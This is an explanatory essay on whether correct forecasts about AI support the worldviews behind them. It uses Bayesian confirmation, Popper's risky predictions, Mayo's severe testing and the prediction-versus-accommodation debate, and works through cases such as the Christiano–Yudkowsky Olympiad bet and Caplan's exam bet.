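# Do correct forecasts validate the worldview behind them in AI debates?

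## What does it mean to say that a forecast proved someone right?

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often cite forecasts they made years ago that came true as a reason to believe their other views about AI. Philosophers of science study this kind of inference as confirmation, and psychologists and statisticians encounter it when they score people's forecasts. The inference is sometimes sound, depending on facts that a successful forecast does not reveal, such as what people with rival views expected and how many other forecasts the same person got wrong.

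In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (24 October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what people had expected, and concluded that nearly all of them, including himself, had expected too little. He had forecast that AI would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The score had reached 94 per cent by September.

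The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man?* on 16 November that the AI bubble had "finally popped". He had been warning of this since August 2023, when he wrote in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* that the revenue needed to justify the industry's valuations "might never come". The technology-heavy Nasdaq lost 10 per cent in the week of his 2026 post, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and fell by nearly 2 per cent more on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop*.

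Todd and Marcus are on opposite sides of an old dispute about the *scaling hypothesis*, the claim that training neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) with more computing power and data will keep producing more general ability. Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, stated it confidently in May 2022, writing, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Todd's version also includes training by reward, more computation when the model answers, and software that lets a model act as an agent.

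The *sceptics* are commentators who think that present AI methods have deep limits, that the business built on them is unsound, or both. Marcus thinks both. In Fortune (2025), he called the scaling hypothesis a premise he had "long argued was unlikely to succeed". Other sceptics go further, and the newsletter Understanding AI places those who think AI is "practically useless" at the far end of the camp.

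Todd's and Marcus's claims can both be accurate, because Todd wrote about what AI systems can do and Marcus about what investors will pay for shares in the companies that build them. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, argued that the technology can thrive while many of the firms that finance it fail, citing the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Spending on networks soared and many bankruptcies followed, but demand eventually caught up with the networks. So the share prices do not refute Todd, and the mathematics scores do not refute Marcus on finance. It is harder to say what each result does support, which requires separating a forecast from the ideas behind it.

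### Forecast, theory and worldview

A *forecast* is a statement, made before anyone knows the outcome, that something will happen or how likely it is. A *theory* is an account of how something works, from which people can derive forecasts. A *worldview* is a set of theories, values and expectations that a person or camp holds. Only part of a worldview bears on any one forecast.

For example, Christopher Columbus was stuck in Jamaica in early 1504 with two beached ships, and the islanders had stopped feeding his crew. He had an almanac with tables of coming eclipses. According to the European Space Agency's *The Eclipse that saved Columbus*, he warned the islanders' leaders that the Moon would disappear the following night unless they cooperated. They laughed at him, but the Moon darkened on schedule, and the islanders brought his men all the food they needed.

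The forecast that the Moon would go dark on 29 February came from the astronomers' theory of how the Moon moves through the Earth's shadow. Columbus gave the islanders a different theory, that God was angry at how they had treated him. His worldview included much more, such as his faith, his view of what the islanders owed him, and his belief that he had sailed most of the way to China.

The eclipse supported the astronomy but not the story about God's anger, because the Moon would have darkened even if the crew had been well fed. Columbus was also badly wrong about geography. He timed the eclipse to work out how far west he had come, and put Jamaica 7 hours and 15 minutes behind the Spanish port of Cádiz. The true difference is 4 hours and 44 minutes, so he had misplaced himself by nearly 38 degrees of longitude. The claim that the eclipse proved Columbus right is therefore incomplete without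 saying what he was right about.

### Two routes from a hit to a worldview

Someone who says that a correct forecast vindicates their worldview may be making either of two arguments, which require different evidence.

One argument is that a correct forecast makes the theory that implied it more credible. If the theory is an important part of a worldview, the worldview becomes more credible too. The model case is Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which implies that a massive body such as the Sun bends light that passes near it. Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the bending during the solar eclipse of May 1919, and the result surprised physicists, who took it as significant support for the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* draws a general principle from the episode: the more surprising the evidence, the more it should raise confidence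 in the theory that entailed it. This argument doesn't depend on Einstein's character or his other opinions, so the eclipse would have supported the theory equally well if a stranger had posted it anonymously.

The other argument is that a correct forecast is evidence that the forecaster judges such matters well, which lends weight to their other claims, including those with no logical connection to the forecast. In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, the philosopher Eric Christian Barnes illustrates the appeal of this argument with a story in which you must choose between two financial advisers. Each has a detailed account of why various investments rose and fell over the past five years, and both accounts fit the data. One adviser gave his account before the five years began, and the other gave hers after they ended. Most people would hire the adviser who gave his account beforehand.

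Many philosophers distrust this preference when it is used to judge the theory itself. As Barnes reports, they object that how well the evidence supports a theory should depend on what the theory states and what the evidence is, not on when its author thought of it or what the author knew or hoped at the time. The objection is a good one for a reader who can examine the theory and the data directly. But the heir in Barnes's story, who cannot tell a sound account of market forces from a clever one, may have little to go on except the advisers' records. Most people who follow the debate about AI are in the same position, which is why appeals to foresight work so well on them.

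The blog essay *Grading World Models* makes a much bolder case for trusting good forecasters. It calls a strong forecasting record "compressed evidence about whose beliefs are disciplined by reality" and says organisations should bring people with such records into high-stakes decisions. This claim is about records built up over many questions, and a single famous success gives much less reason for trust.

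Either argument can fail while the other succeeds. In Jamaica the argument through the theory succeeds, since the eclipse supported the tables in the almanac. The argument through the forecaster fails, because reading a date out of a book showed nothing about his own judgement, and he got his longitude badly wrong. For the reverse case, imagine a fisherman who has called storms correctly for thirty years and attributes them to the moods of a sea spirit. His neighbours should haul in their boats when he tells them to, but they have no reason to believe in the spirit, because a man who had unknowingly learned to read the clouds would have done as well.

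Sometimes both arguments fail. *Grading World Models* opens with a faith healer who treats a rattlesnake bite with chewed herbs. Most people survive snake bites no matter who treats them, so if the healer forecasts that the patient will live and the patient does, we learn almost nothing about the herbs or the healer.

Marcus's case shows why it matters which argument someone is making. He has given a technical reason for expecting the bubble to burst: AI systems cannot be reliable without "world models", by which he means internal representations of how things are and behave, and without reliability profits are limited. A fall in share prices could support that reasoning because his theory predicts it. But Marcus also thinks that AI more firmly connected to symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and logic, might prove far more valuable than today's systems. Share prices don't bear directly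 on that claim. November's market could support it only as evidence of Marcus's general reliability, and judging his reliability would require looking at everything else he has forecast.

### Belief in degrees

The usual way to measure how much an event supports a theory starts from the idea that belief comes in degrees. A person may be nearly certain of being alive tomorrow but only fairly confident that a lecture will go well. Philosophers express these degrees as probabilities between 0 and 1. The probability someone gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence is their *prior*, and the probability they give it afterwards is their *posterior*.

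The rule that connects them is Bayes' theorem, after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probabilities of two claims. A racehorse at odds of 7 to 5 to win has 7 chances in 12 of winning and 5 in 12 of losing. In this form the rule reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable the event was under one theory than under its rival. If the theories are A and B and the event is E, the rule in full is:

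P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

The probability of A given E equals P(A) × P(E given A) / P(E), and the same holds for B. Dividing the first expression by the second cancels P(E), so nobody has to decide how probable the event was overall, only how strongly each theory led us to expect it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example from American mortality figures. J. Doe is chosen at random from the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000. About 2.4 million of them died that year, so the prior odds that Doe died are 2.4 million to 272.6 million, or roughly 1 to 114. We then learn that Doe was at least 75. Of those who died, 57 per cent were that old, compared with 5.6 per cent of those who survived. The Bayes factor is 57 divided by 5.6, or a little over 10. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor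 gives odds of about 1 to 11 that Doe died, or a probability of 8.2 per cent.

An event can make a theory ten times more probable and still leave it improbable, if it was improbable enough to begin with. For example, a person's old age is strong evidence that they died in a given year, even though they very probably survived it. When people say a forecast "proved" someone right, they tend to confuse strong evidence for a theory with a high probability that the theory is true.

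A Bayes factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a factor below 1 moves them towards the rival. The snake-bite patient's recovery has a factor close to 1, because recovery was nearly as probable with useless herbs as with good ones. In the 1919 case the theory entailed the event, so the numerator was 1. The less probable the bending of light was on any other view, the smaller the denominator and the larger the factor.

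Because the factor compares two theories, the same event can be strong evidence in one dispute and almost none in another. Todd's 94 per cent on FrontierMath was far more probable if AI methods still had plenty of room to improve than if they were close to a ceiling. It is much weaker evidence on whether larger training runs or better algorithms were responsible, since either could have produced the score.

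The fall in share prices was more probable if the industry's finances were fragile than if they were sound, so it is some evidence for that part of what Marcus believes. But we would expect trouble in the market both if AI has deep technical limits and if AI works well but its builders borrowed too much, so the factor between those two theories is probably close to 1. Other possible causes weaken the evidence further. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported fears that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Croucher added rising interest rates and a scandal that briefly cost Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, its chief executive. Any of these could have pulled share prices down even if the industry's technology and finances were both sound.

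## How much should one correct forecast change our minds?

How strongly a correct forecast can support a theory depends heavily on how probable the event was under the rival theory. A probability can't exceed 1, so the Bayes factor can't exceed 1 divided by the event's probability under the rival. If that probability was 50 per cent, even a perfectly confident forecast gives a factor of only 2. If it was 1 per cent, the factor can be as high as 100.

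A correct forecast that every side expected, like the snake-bite patient's recovery, gives almost no support to any of them. Suppose that in 2022 an enthusiast was 99 per cent sure that AI companies would release better chatbots within two years, and a doubter was 95 per cent sure. The factor is 99 divided by 95, or 1.04, which moves someone undecided between them from 50 to 51 per cent confidence in the enthusiast's view.

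An event can also support a theory that made it improbable, as long as the rival theory made it even less probable. An event with a probability of 2 per cent under one theory and 1 per cent under the other favours the first by a factor of 2, the same as an event with probabilities of 100 and 50 per cent.

### Risky predictions and vague ones

In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), the philosopher Karl Popper counted it as a weakness when a theory could explain every case. He described two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who gives his life trying to save the child. Sigmund Freud's followers could explain the first man by repression and the second by sublimation. Alfred Adler's followers could explain both by feelings of inferiority, since the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could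 think of no human behaviour that either school could not explain.

Popper contrasted them with Einstein, whose theory would have been in serious trouble if starlight had not bent near the Sun. He concluded that a success should count only if it comes from a *risky prediction*, one where someone who did not know the theory would have expected an event that contradicted it. In Bayesian terms, rival views must give the event a low probability. Popper would have rejected this translation, because he held that passing risky tests "corroborates" a theory without making it more probable.

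A vague forecast limits both how much a forecaster can gain from being right and how much they can lose from being wrong. Suppose two people forecast a benchmark score for the end of the year, and we divide the scale from 0 to 100 into ten equal bands. She puts 80 per cent on the 70s and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine bands. He puts 10 per cent on every band. If the score is 74, the result favours her forecast by a factor of 8. If the score falls in any other band, to which she gave only about 2 per cent, the result favours his forecast by a factor of 4.5.

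Forecasts in words are often worse evidence, because nobody can tell what probability they give to anything. Marcus's 2023 warning that the revenue "might never come" is compatible with the revenue coming or not coming. Todd's forecast of 32 per cent on FrontierMath was precise enough to be badly wrong, so it could have counted in his favour had it been right.

The psychologist Paul Meehl turned Popper's idea into a matter of degree. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) he imagined a theory of climate. If it predicts rain at some time next April, and rain falls, nobody is impressed. If it correctly predicts rain on exactly 7 of the 30 days, people might take notice but would suspect luck. If it correctly names the seven days, people start to take the theory seriously, and if it also gets the number of inches right for each day, they will think there must be a lot of truth in it.

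We can put rough numbers on his example. Someone who knows only that it usually rains on about 7 days in April would give "exactly 7" a probability of around 17 per cent, if the days are independent. If it does rain on 7 days, the odds in favour of a theory that was certain of 7 rise by a factor of about 6 against that baseline. There are 2,035,800 ways to choose 7 days out of 30, so naming the right days as well multiplies that factor by about two million, at least against a rival who has no idea which days will be wet.

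Meehl also proposed a simple index. He divided the range of results a theory allows by the whole range that seemed possible beforehand, then subtracted the answer from 1 to get what he called the theory's "intolerance". If April's rainfall could be anything from 0 to 10 inches, a theory that allows 1 to 9 inches has an intolerance of 0.2, and a theory that allows 4 to 5 has 0.9. He then multiplied this by a measure of how close the result came to the prediction, so a theory that made a narrow prediction can get some credit for a near miss.

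He was criticizing his own field, psychology, where researchers typically predicted only that one group would score higher than another. Two groups almost always differ a little, so a worthless theory has about an even chance of getting the direction right. The factor for a correct prediction of that kind can't be more than about 2. Many forecasts about AI also predict only a direction, for example that models will get better or that a share price will fall.

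### How severe was the test?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo agrees with Popper that a success must be hard to achieve to support a claim, but she applies this requirement to the test itself. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that data are not evidence for a claim if the method that produced them had little chance of exposing the claim's flaws. A claim passes a *severe test* when it does well on a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. For example, an A is not evidence that an essay is good if the teacher gives every essay an A.

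Mayo objects that comparing likelihoods (the probabilities that each theory gives to the evidence) ignores whether a theory was written to fit the evidence. Suppose you toss a fair coin 20 times and write down the sequence. The hypothesis that the coin had to produce exactly that sequence gives the result a probability of 1, while the hypothesis that the coin is fair gives it 1 in 1,048,576. The likelihoods favour the false hypothesis by more than a million to one. Anyone who has seen the tosses can write a matching hypothesis for any sequence, so this method is certain to mislead us and doesn't test the hypothesis.

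Bayesians reply that Bayes' rule also depends on prior probabilities. There is one hypothesis of this kind for each of the 1,048,576 possible sequences. Someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the coin must produce some fixed sequence has to divide that 1 per cent among all of them, so the hypothesis that fits the result started at about one in a hundred million. Multiplying by a million brings it back to 1 per cent, the same probability the person gave to a fixed sequence before the tosses.

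They can add that likelihoods are unlikely to mislead badly when both theories are specified beforehand. If theory B is true, the probability of seeing evidence that favours theory A by a factor of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20. This is because each such result is at least 20 times as probable on A as on B, and A's probabilities for all of them together can't add up to more than 1. The statistician Richard Royall emphasized this bound in defending likelihood methods.

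Mayo objects that the Bayesian blames the low prior of the silly hypothesis when the fault is in the method. Plausible claims can have terrible evidence too. Suppose a study finds that exercise is good for the heart, but the researchers would have reported this whatever their data looked like. We may rightly go on believing the claim, but we also want to be able to say that the study added no support for it. A Bayesian can say this by treating the report as the evidence, since a report that was certain to appear has a factor of 1. The two sides do disagree about whether it matters, once the data are in, that the researchers had planned to keep collecting until the result looked good. Many Bayesians hold that it doesn't, while Mayo thinks it matters a great deal.

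For most forecasts about AI, the choice between them matters less than whether people ask how the forecast came to be correct. Mayo's coin example also has little force when two people each wrote down their probabilities before the event, as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did, because neither could tailor a number to the result.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI progress to be fast but fairly continuous. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, expects more abrupt jumps. In November 2021 they looked for a question they disagreed about that would be settled soon, and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which school students attempt six problems worth 42 points in total.

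Christiano set out the terms early the next year in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16. Christiano later said he was treating Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16 per cent. He also gave a 4 per cent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picks problem 6.

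The deadline remained ambiguous because Yudkowsky had at one point written of the capability existing by the end of 2025, which would have given him several more months. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked for the stricter reading, which required the AI to be built before the contest.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal performance. Each company's model scored 35 out of 42 by solving five of the six problems, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Christiano had given a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model solved problem 6. The market on the gold medal resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

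The Bayes factor is 16 divided by 8, or 2, in favour of Yudkowsky. Had no AI won gold, the factor would have been 84 divided by 92, or about 0.91. The table shows how each result changes the probability that Yudkowsky's view is the right one of the two.

| Prior for Yudkowsky's view | After a gold medal | After no gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 10% | 18% | 9% |

A miss would have barely changed anyone's mind, because both men expected one. This asymmetry is fair because the expected changes cancel exactly. Someone who began at 50 per cent should have given a gold medal a 12 per cent chance, the average of the two forecasts. They then had a 12 per cent chance of moving up by about 17 points and an 88 per cent chance of moving down by about 2. If the expected changes did not cancel, the person could have improved on their prior before the contest.

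The AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions about AI, records the result as a hit for Yudkowsky. That is a strange label, because he gave the event a 16 per cent chance and so thought it probably wouldn't happen. He deserves credit for giving it twice the probability that Christiano did.

Christiano had written down in advance what he would conclude. If Yudkowsky won, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit", a bit being a factor of 2. If Yudkowsky lost, Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit. A Yudkowsky win would also raise Christiano's probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) from 25 per cent to perhaps 40, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in what AI can do, from about 30 per cent to 50. In odds, these are increases by factors of 2 and 2.3.

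He also thought the result would reveal little about deep facts of intelligence. He thought it would also show little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. He said he would change his views somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

Yudkowsky's comments under the post were mostly about other questions. He stressed that they settled on this bet only after he had named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want a win to count for more than a factor of 2, and invited him to state a higher probability beforehand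 so that he would also lose more if he was wrong.

### Does the number belong to the worldview?

The 8 and 16 per cent used so far are two people's estimates after a few hours' thought, not what their worldviews imply about the Olympiad. Christiano started below 4 per cent and moved up to 8 after looking at past problems and the scores needed for medals, without changing his view of how AI develops. If he had said 4 per cent, the factor would have been 4, and an undecided reader would have ended at 80 per cent for Yudkowsky instead of 67.

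In *State of the field*, a survey of philosophical work on prediction, Douglas and Magnus distinguish a theory that scientists can test from its *framework*, the partly unstated background that motivates the theory and supplies the extra assumptions it needs. When the theory succeeds, its framework gains some support, because the theory connects the framework to the successful prediction. The Olympiad bet had hardly any theory to make that connection, and Christiano described the bet as mostly "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in.

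Readers of Christiano's post objected on these grounds. He had originally suggested that someone who gave the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight if Yudkowsky won. One commenter replied that a factor of about 1.05 would be more reasonable, given how little effort either had spent on the question. Christiano largely agreed, moved the suggestion to a footnote, and wrote that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

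A simple model shows how much the factor shrinks if the worldviews may not have produced the difference between the two numbers. Suppose there is a one in four chance that they did. Otherwise the difference came from guesswork about the contest, and both worldviews implied the same 12 per cent. The probability of gold is then 13 per cent on Yudkowsky's worldview (a quarter of 16 plus three quarters of 12) and 11 per cent on Christiano's (a quarter of 8 plus three quarters of 12). The factor falls from 2 to 1.18, and an undecided reader moves from 50 per cent to 54. To get the commenter's 1.05, the chance that the worldviews produced the difference would have to be about 7 per cent.

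I would not conclude from this that stated probabilities are useless. 

Without stated probabilities, nobody could have computed a factor, and each man's admirers could have claimed whatever they liked. The factor is close to an upper limit on how far this result should move us between the worldviews, unless we have reason to think that a forecaster understated what his own view implied. Christiano made the general point while discussing other bets, writing that worldviews don't usually "get falsified so much as modestly undermined".

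### The theory nobody listed

A Bayes factor compares only the theories someone chooses to include. Yudkowsky did better than Christiano, but other people did better than both. One commenter on the post gave 30 per cent, and another thought most people working in deep learning would go higher than Yudkowsky's 16. Early traders on the prediction market put the probability at 58 per cent before someone bet it down to 40.

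Suppose Christiano gave the gold medal an 8 per cent chance, Yudkowsky 16 and the commenter 30, and we start by thinking their three views equally probable. After the medal, the probabilities of the views are in the ratio 8 to 16 to 30. Christiano's view falls from 33 per cent to 15, Yudkowsky's falls to 30, and the commenter's rises to 56. Yudkowsky's view becomes less probable even though he won the bet, because the commenter, who was not part of it, had given the medal a higher chance.

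Likewise, when two camps in a larger dispute treat a result as a contest between them, the winner's view may still explain the result poorly, and a duller third view, such as that of the engineers doing the work, may deserve most of the credit. But the third view must have been on record before the result, or follow from something that was. Otherwise, someone could make up a view afterwards that gives the result a probability of 1, like claiming after a coin toss that the coin had to land that way.

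### An economist's exam

The economist Bryan Caplan of George Mason University has described how a forecast that went against him changed his views. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT his midterm exam in labour economics, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, he argued that at least 95 per cent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, bet him $500 that by 30 January 2029 an AI of Barnett's choice would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms.

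About two months later, OpenAI released GPT-4. It scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, an A, and would have placed fourth in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years and a mix of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he added. He did not concede the bet, but he put his chance of still winning by luck at 10 to 15 per cent. Barnett was more cautious in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. He had graded the answers himself, found that GPT-4 did not get its A by a large margin, and was not yet sure that current AI could win the bet.

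Caplan's first explanation for GPT-4's A was that its training data included his blog post with the answers. If so, a model that understood no economics might have done as well, and the exam was not a severe test in Mayo's sense. Friends assured him that this hadn't happened, but he tested it by giving GPT-4 the midterm from an entirely new course, for which no earlier Caplan exams existed. It scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. "This is the real deal," he wrote in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. Although the grade was the same, the second exam was much better evidence because it ruled out the most obvious way for a weak model to get an A.

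A prior as low as Caplan's takes a lot of evidence to overcome. If only 5 per cent of hyped technologies deliver what was promised, the odds on any one of them are 1 to 19. Bringing those odds to even takes evidence that is 19 times as likely if the technology works as if it doesn't. Caplan seems to have moved at least that far on whether the technology works. He called GPT-4 the exception to his rule, and later in 2023 he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, that Barnett had been right on the substance.

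He changed his mind much less about what AI will do to the world. In the same interview he went back to base rates, saying that electricity took about 30 years to start living up to its potential and that about 80 years passed between the first telephone call and the first true transatlantic one. He expected people and laws to slow AI down in the same way. His reasoning is partly sound, because a technology that works but spreads slowly and one that works and soon transforms the economy would both get an A on the exam, so the factor between them is close to 1. A reader of *AI Bet!* had already warned that exam results might have little to do with the skills jobs require.

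But Caplan's original 95 per cent covered technologies that underdeliver for any reason, and he had used it to forecast the exam. When a method gives a confident wrong answer, we should trust it less on the next question, even if that question is different. When the bet began, another reader pointed out that someone who always applies that base rate will be right at least 95 per cent of the time but will miss every technology that matters until it is too obvious to ignore.

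Caplan later made a second bet, with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan wrote that he was still sceptical that AI would do anything dramatic soon, and expected it to take decades, like electricity or the internet. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if in any year through 2044 the world economy is at least four times its 2024 size or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. At those stakes, Caplan comes out ahead on average only if Karnofsky's chance of winning is below about 17 per cent.

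## Does a forecast count for more because it was made in advance?

The two probabilities in a Bayes factor depend on what each theory implies, not on when anyone made the forecast. Yet most people choosing between Barnes's two financial advisers would pick the one who gave his account beforehand. Philosophers call fitting a theory to known facts *accommodation*. *Predictivism* is the view that evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it. This matters in AI debates because few people wrote down precise forecasts years ago, and many now argue that events fit what they believed all along.

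William Whewell argued in the nineteenth century that a theory can't correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" but should not impress scientists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018).

### The case against dates

Those who side with Mill object, as Barnes reports, that support depends on the theory and the evidence, not on dates. Syrjänen's *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* (2022) illustrates this with general relativity. If physicists had already known that starlight bends near the Sun, and Einstein had used that fact to build his theory, it would be strange to have less confidence in relativity today, since the theory and the evidence would be the same. Predictivism also seems to make ignorance a virtue, because a theorist would do better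 not to know a fact than to know it and use it.

The economist John Maynard Keynes, who also wrote on probability, called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary." He explained that people believe in it because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has other grounds for it. Those grounds and the data together support it better than the data alone support a hypothesis made up to fit them. But if the early hypothesis was only a guess, proposing it before the data adds nothing to its value.

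The philosopher Colin Howson made a similar point with probabilities. As an invented example, suppose two theories each start with a 10 per cent probability. The first implies the observed result. The second has an adjustable number with ten equally plausible settings, only one of which gives that result. If a supporter chooses that setting after seeing the result, the adjusted version fits perfectly, but it started at only 1 per cent, so the first theory ends up ten times as probable. The ratio would be the same if the supporter had guessed the setting beforehand, because the adjusted version would still have started at 1 per cent.

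### Ninety-nine coin tosses

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, answered that our evidence can include how a theory came about as well as the data it fits. In his example, a woman watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin, and the results look random. When we ask her for the outcomes of the first 100 tosses, she reads back the 99 results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Most people think she has about an even chance of being right about that last toss.

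Suppose that a man writes down all 100 outcomes before the first toss. The first 99 tosses match his list exactly, and the list gives heads for the last one. People now think heads is nearly certain. The man and the woman have asserted the same 100 outcomes, and the same 99 results support them both, but he predicted those results and she accommodated them.

Maher's explanation is that the man almost certainly has a reliable method of predicting the coin. Suppose we began by giving this a chance of one in a billion billion. Someone with a perfect method is certain to get 99 tosses right, while someone guessing has a 1 in 2^99 chance, or about 1 in 634 billion billion billion. His success therefore multiplies the prior odds by 2^99, which makes them about 634 billion to 1 that he has a method. The woman would have read back the 99 results correctly with or without a method, so her factor is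 1 and the odds that she has one don't change.

This works only because we are unsure about the man's method. If we knew he was guessing, we would give his last prediction an even chance of being right no matter how well he had done so far, and if we knew his method was perfect, we would have believed the whole list from the start.

Maher thinks chemists gave Dmitri Mendeleyev's periodic table more credit for elements he had predicted than they would have if those elements had already been known. The 1871 table covered 62 elements, and Mendeleyev filled three of its gaps with detailed descriptions of elements nobody had found. Chemists were sceptical of such patterns. When John Newlands presented one in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. Then chemists discovered gallium and scandium, which matched two of Mendeleyev's descriptions, and became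 much more confident in the third before anyone had found it. Maher argues that going from 62 elements to 64 added too little data to explain this change. Historians and philosophers still disagree about how much the order of events influenced the chemists.

Howson and the physicist Allan Franklin replied in 1991 that Maher's arguments do not support predictivism, and they questioned the assumptions of his proof. Ten years later the philosopher Marc Lange altered the coin example. Suppose the 99 results strictly alternate between tails and heads, and both the woman who watched them and the man who predicted them say the next toss will continue the pattern. We then trust her about as much as him, even though she only accommodated the data.

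Lange explains the change with an idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An *arbitrary conjunction* is a statement whose parts are unrelated, such as "the Sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number", so learning that one part is true gives us no reason to believe the other. An irregular list of tosses looks like an arbitrary conjunction, and the man's success in predicting it suggests that something we haven't noticed connects the tosses. When the results alternate, we can see the connection ourselves and don't need his success as a clue.

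### How the theory was built

John Worrall, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, rejects Lange's explanation and considers Maher's a less well-formulated version of his own. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), he argues that how much evidence supports a theory depends on whether anyone needed that evidence to build the theory, not on which came first.

Many theories have a core claim and some adjustable numbers, called *free parameters*. The wave theory of light, for example, leaves open the wavelength of each colour. A physicist can work out the wavelength of sodium light from the bright and dark bands it makes after passing through two slits. The theory then fits those bands, but because the physicist used them to set the wavelength, the fit doesn't support the claim that light is a wave. If the theory correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit using the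 same wavelength, that does support the claim.

A fact known before a theory was proposed can therefore count fully as evidence for it. Astronomers had known since antiquity that planets sometimes seem to move backwards. This follows directly from Copernicus's idea that the Earth and the planets circle the Sun, because the Earth periodically passes other planets. In Ptolemy's system, where everything circles the Earth, astronomers had to add smaller circles and adjust them to match what they saw. The backward motion supports Copernicus's core idea and not Ptolemy's, even though Ptolemy's came first.

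Data used to build a claim can also be good evidence for it. Mayo gives the example of working out a class's average exam score from the list of scores. The scores are the only source of the claim, and they establish it beyond doubt.

Accommodation is riskier when the data contain errors. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argue that someone fitting a theory to such data may *overfit* them, matching the errors as well as the underlying pattern. Suppose a plant grows exactly 2 cm a week, and a gardener measures it with a crude ruler for four weeks. We fit her measurements with the best straight line, which has two adjustable numbers, and with a cubic, which has four and so can pass through any four points.

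| Week | True height (cm) | Measured | Straight line | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 5.9 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 7.7 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | – | 9.5 | 20 |
| 6 | 12 | – | 11.3 | 47 |

The cubic fits all four measurements exactly but predicts that the plant will be 47 cm tall in week 6. The line misses every measurement, but its prediction for week 6 is within a centimetre of the actual height.

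We could have doubted the cubic before week 5. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed that we can estimate how well a family of curves will predict by taking the logarithm of the probability that its best-fitting curve gives to the data, then subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. If the gardener's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the cubic's logarithm is 0.9 higher than the line's, but the cubic has two more parameters, so the line scores 1.1 higher.

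Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory on the first part and successfully predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If we can score both theories, it makes no difference that Penny predicted data that Annie used to build hers. If we can't see the theories or don't know how the scientists built them, Penny's success is a reason to prefer her theory, because a theory that overfitted the early data would probably have missed the later data.

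In the AI debate, there is usually no way to measure how easily a commentator's worldview can be adjusted to fit events. A forecast written down beforehand therefore gives some protection against a worldview that its owner has adjusted to fit the news.

### Symptoms of something else

Barnes thinks the grounds on which someone publicly endorsed a theory matter more than how they built it. Someone who endorses a theory before the evidence arrives must have other reasons to believe it, based on their background beliefs. If the theory's prediction comes true, it supports those beliefs as well as the theory. Someone who endorses the theory after seeing the evidence may have had no other reason to believe it, in which case the evidence doesn't support their background beliefs.

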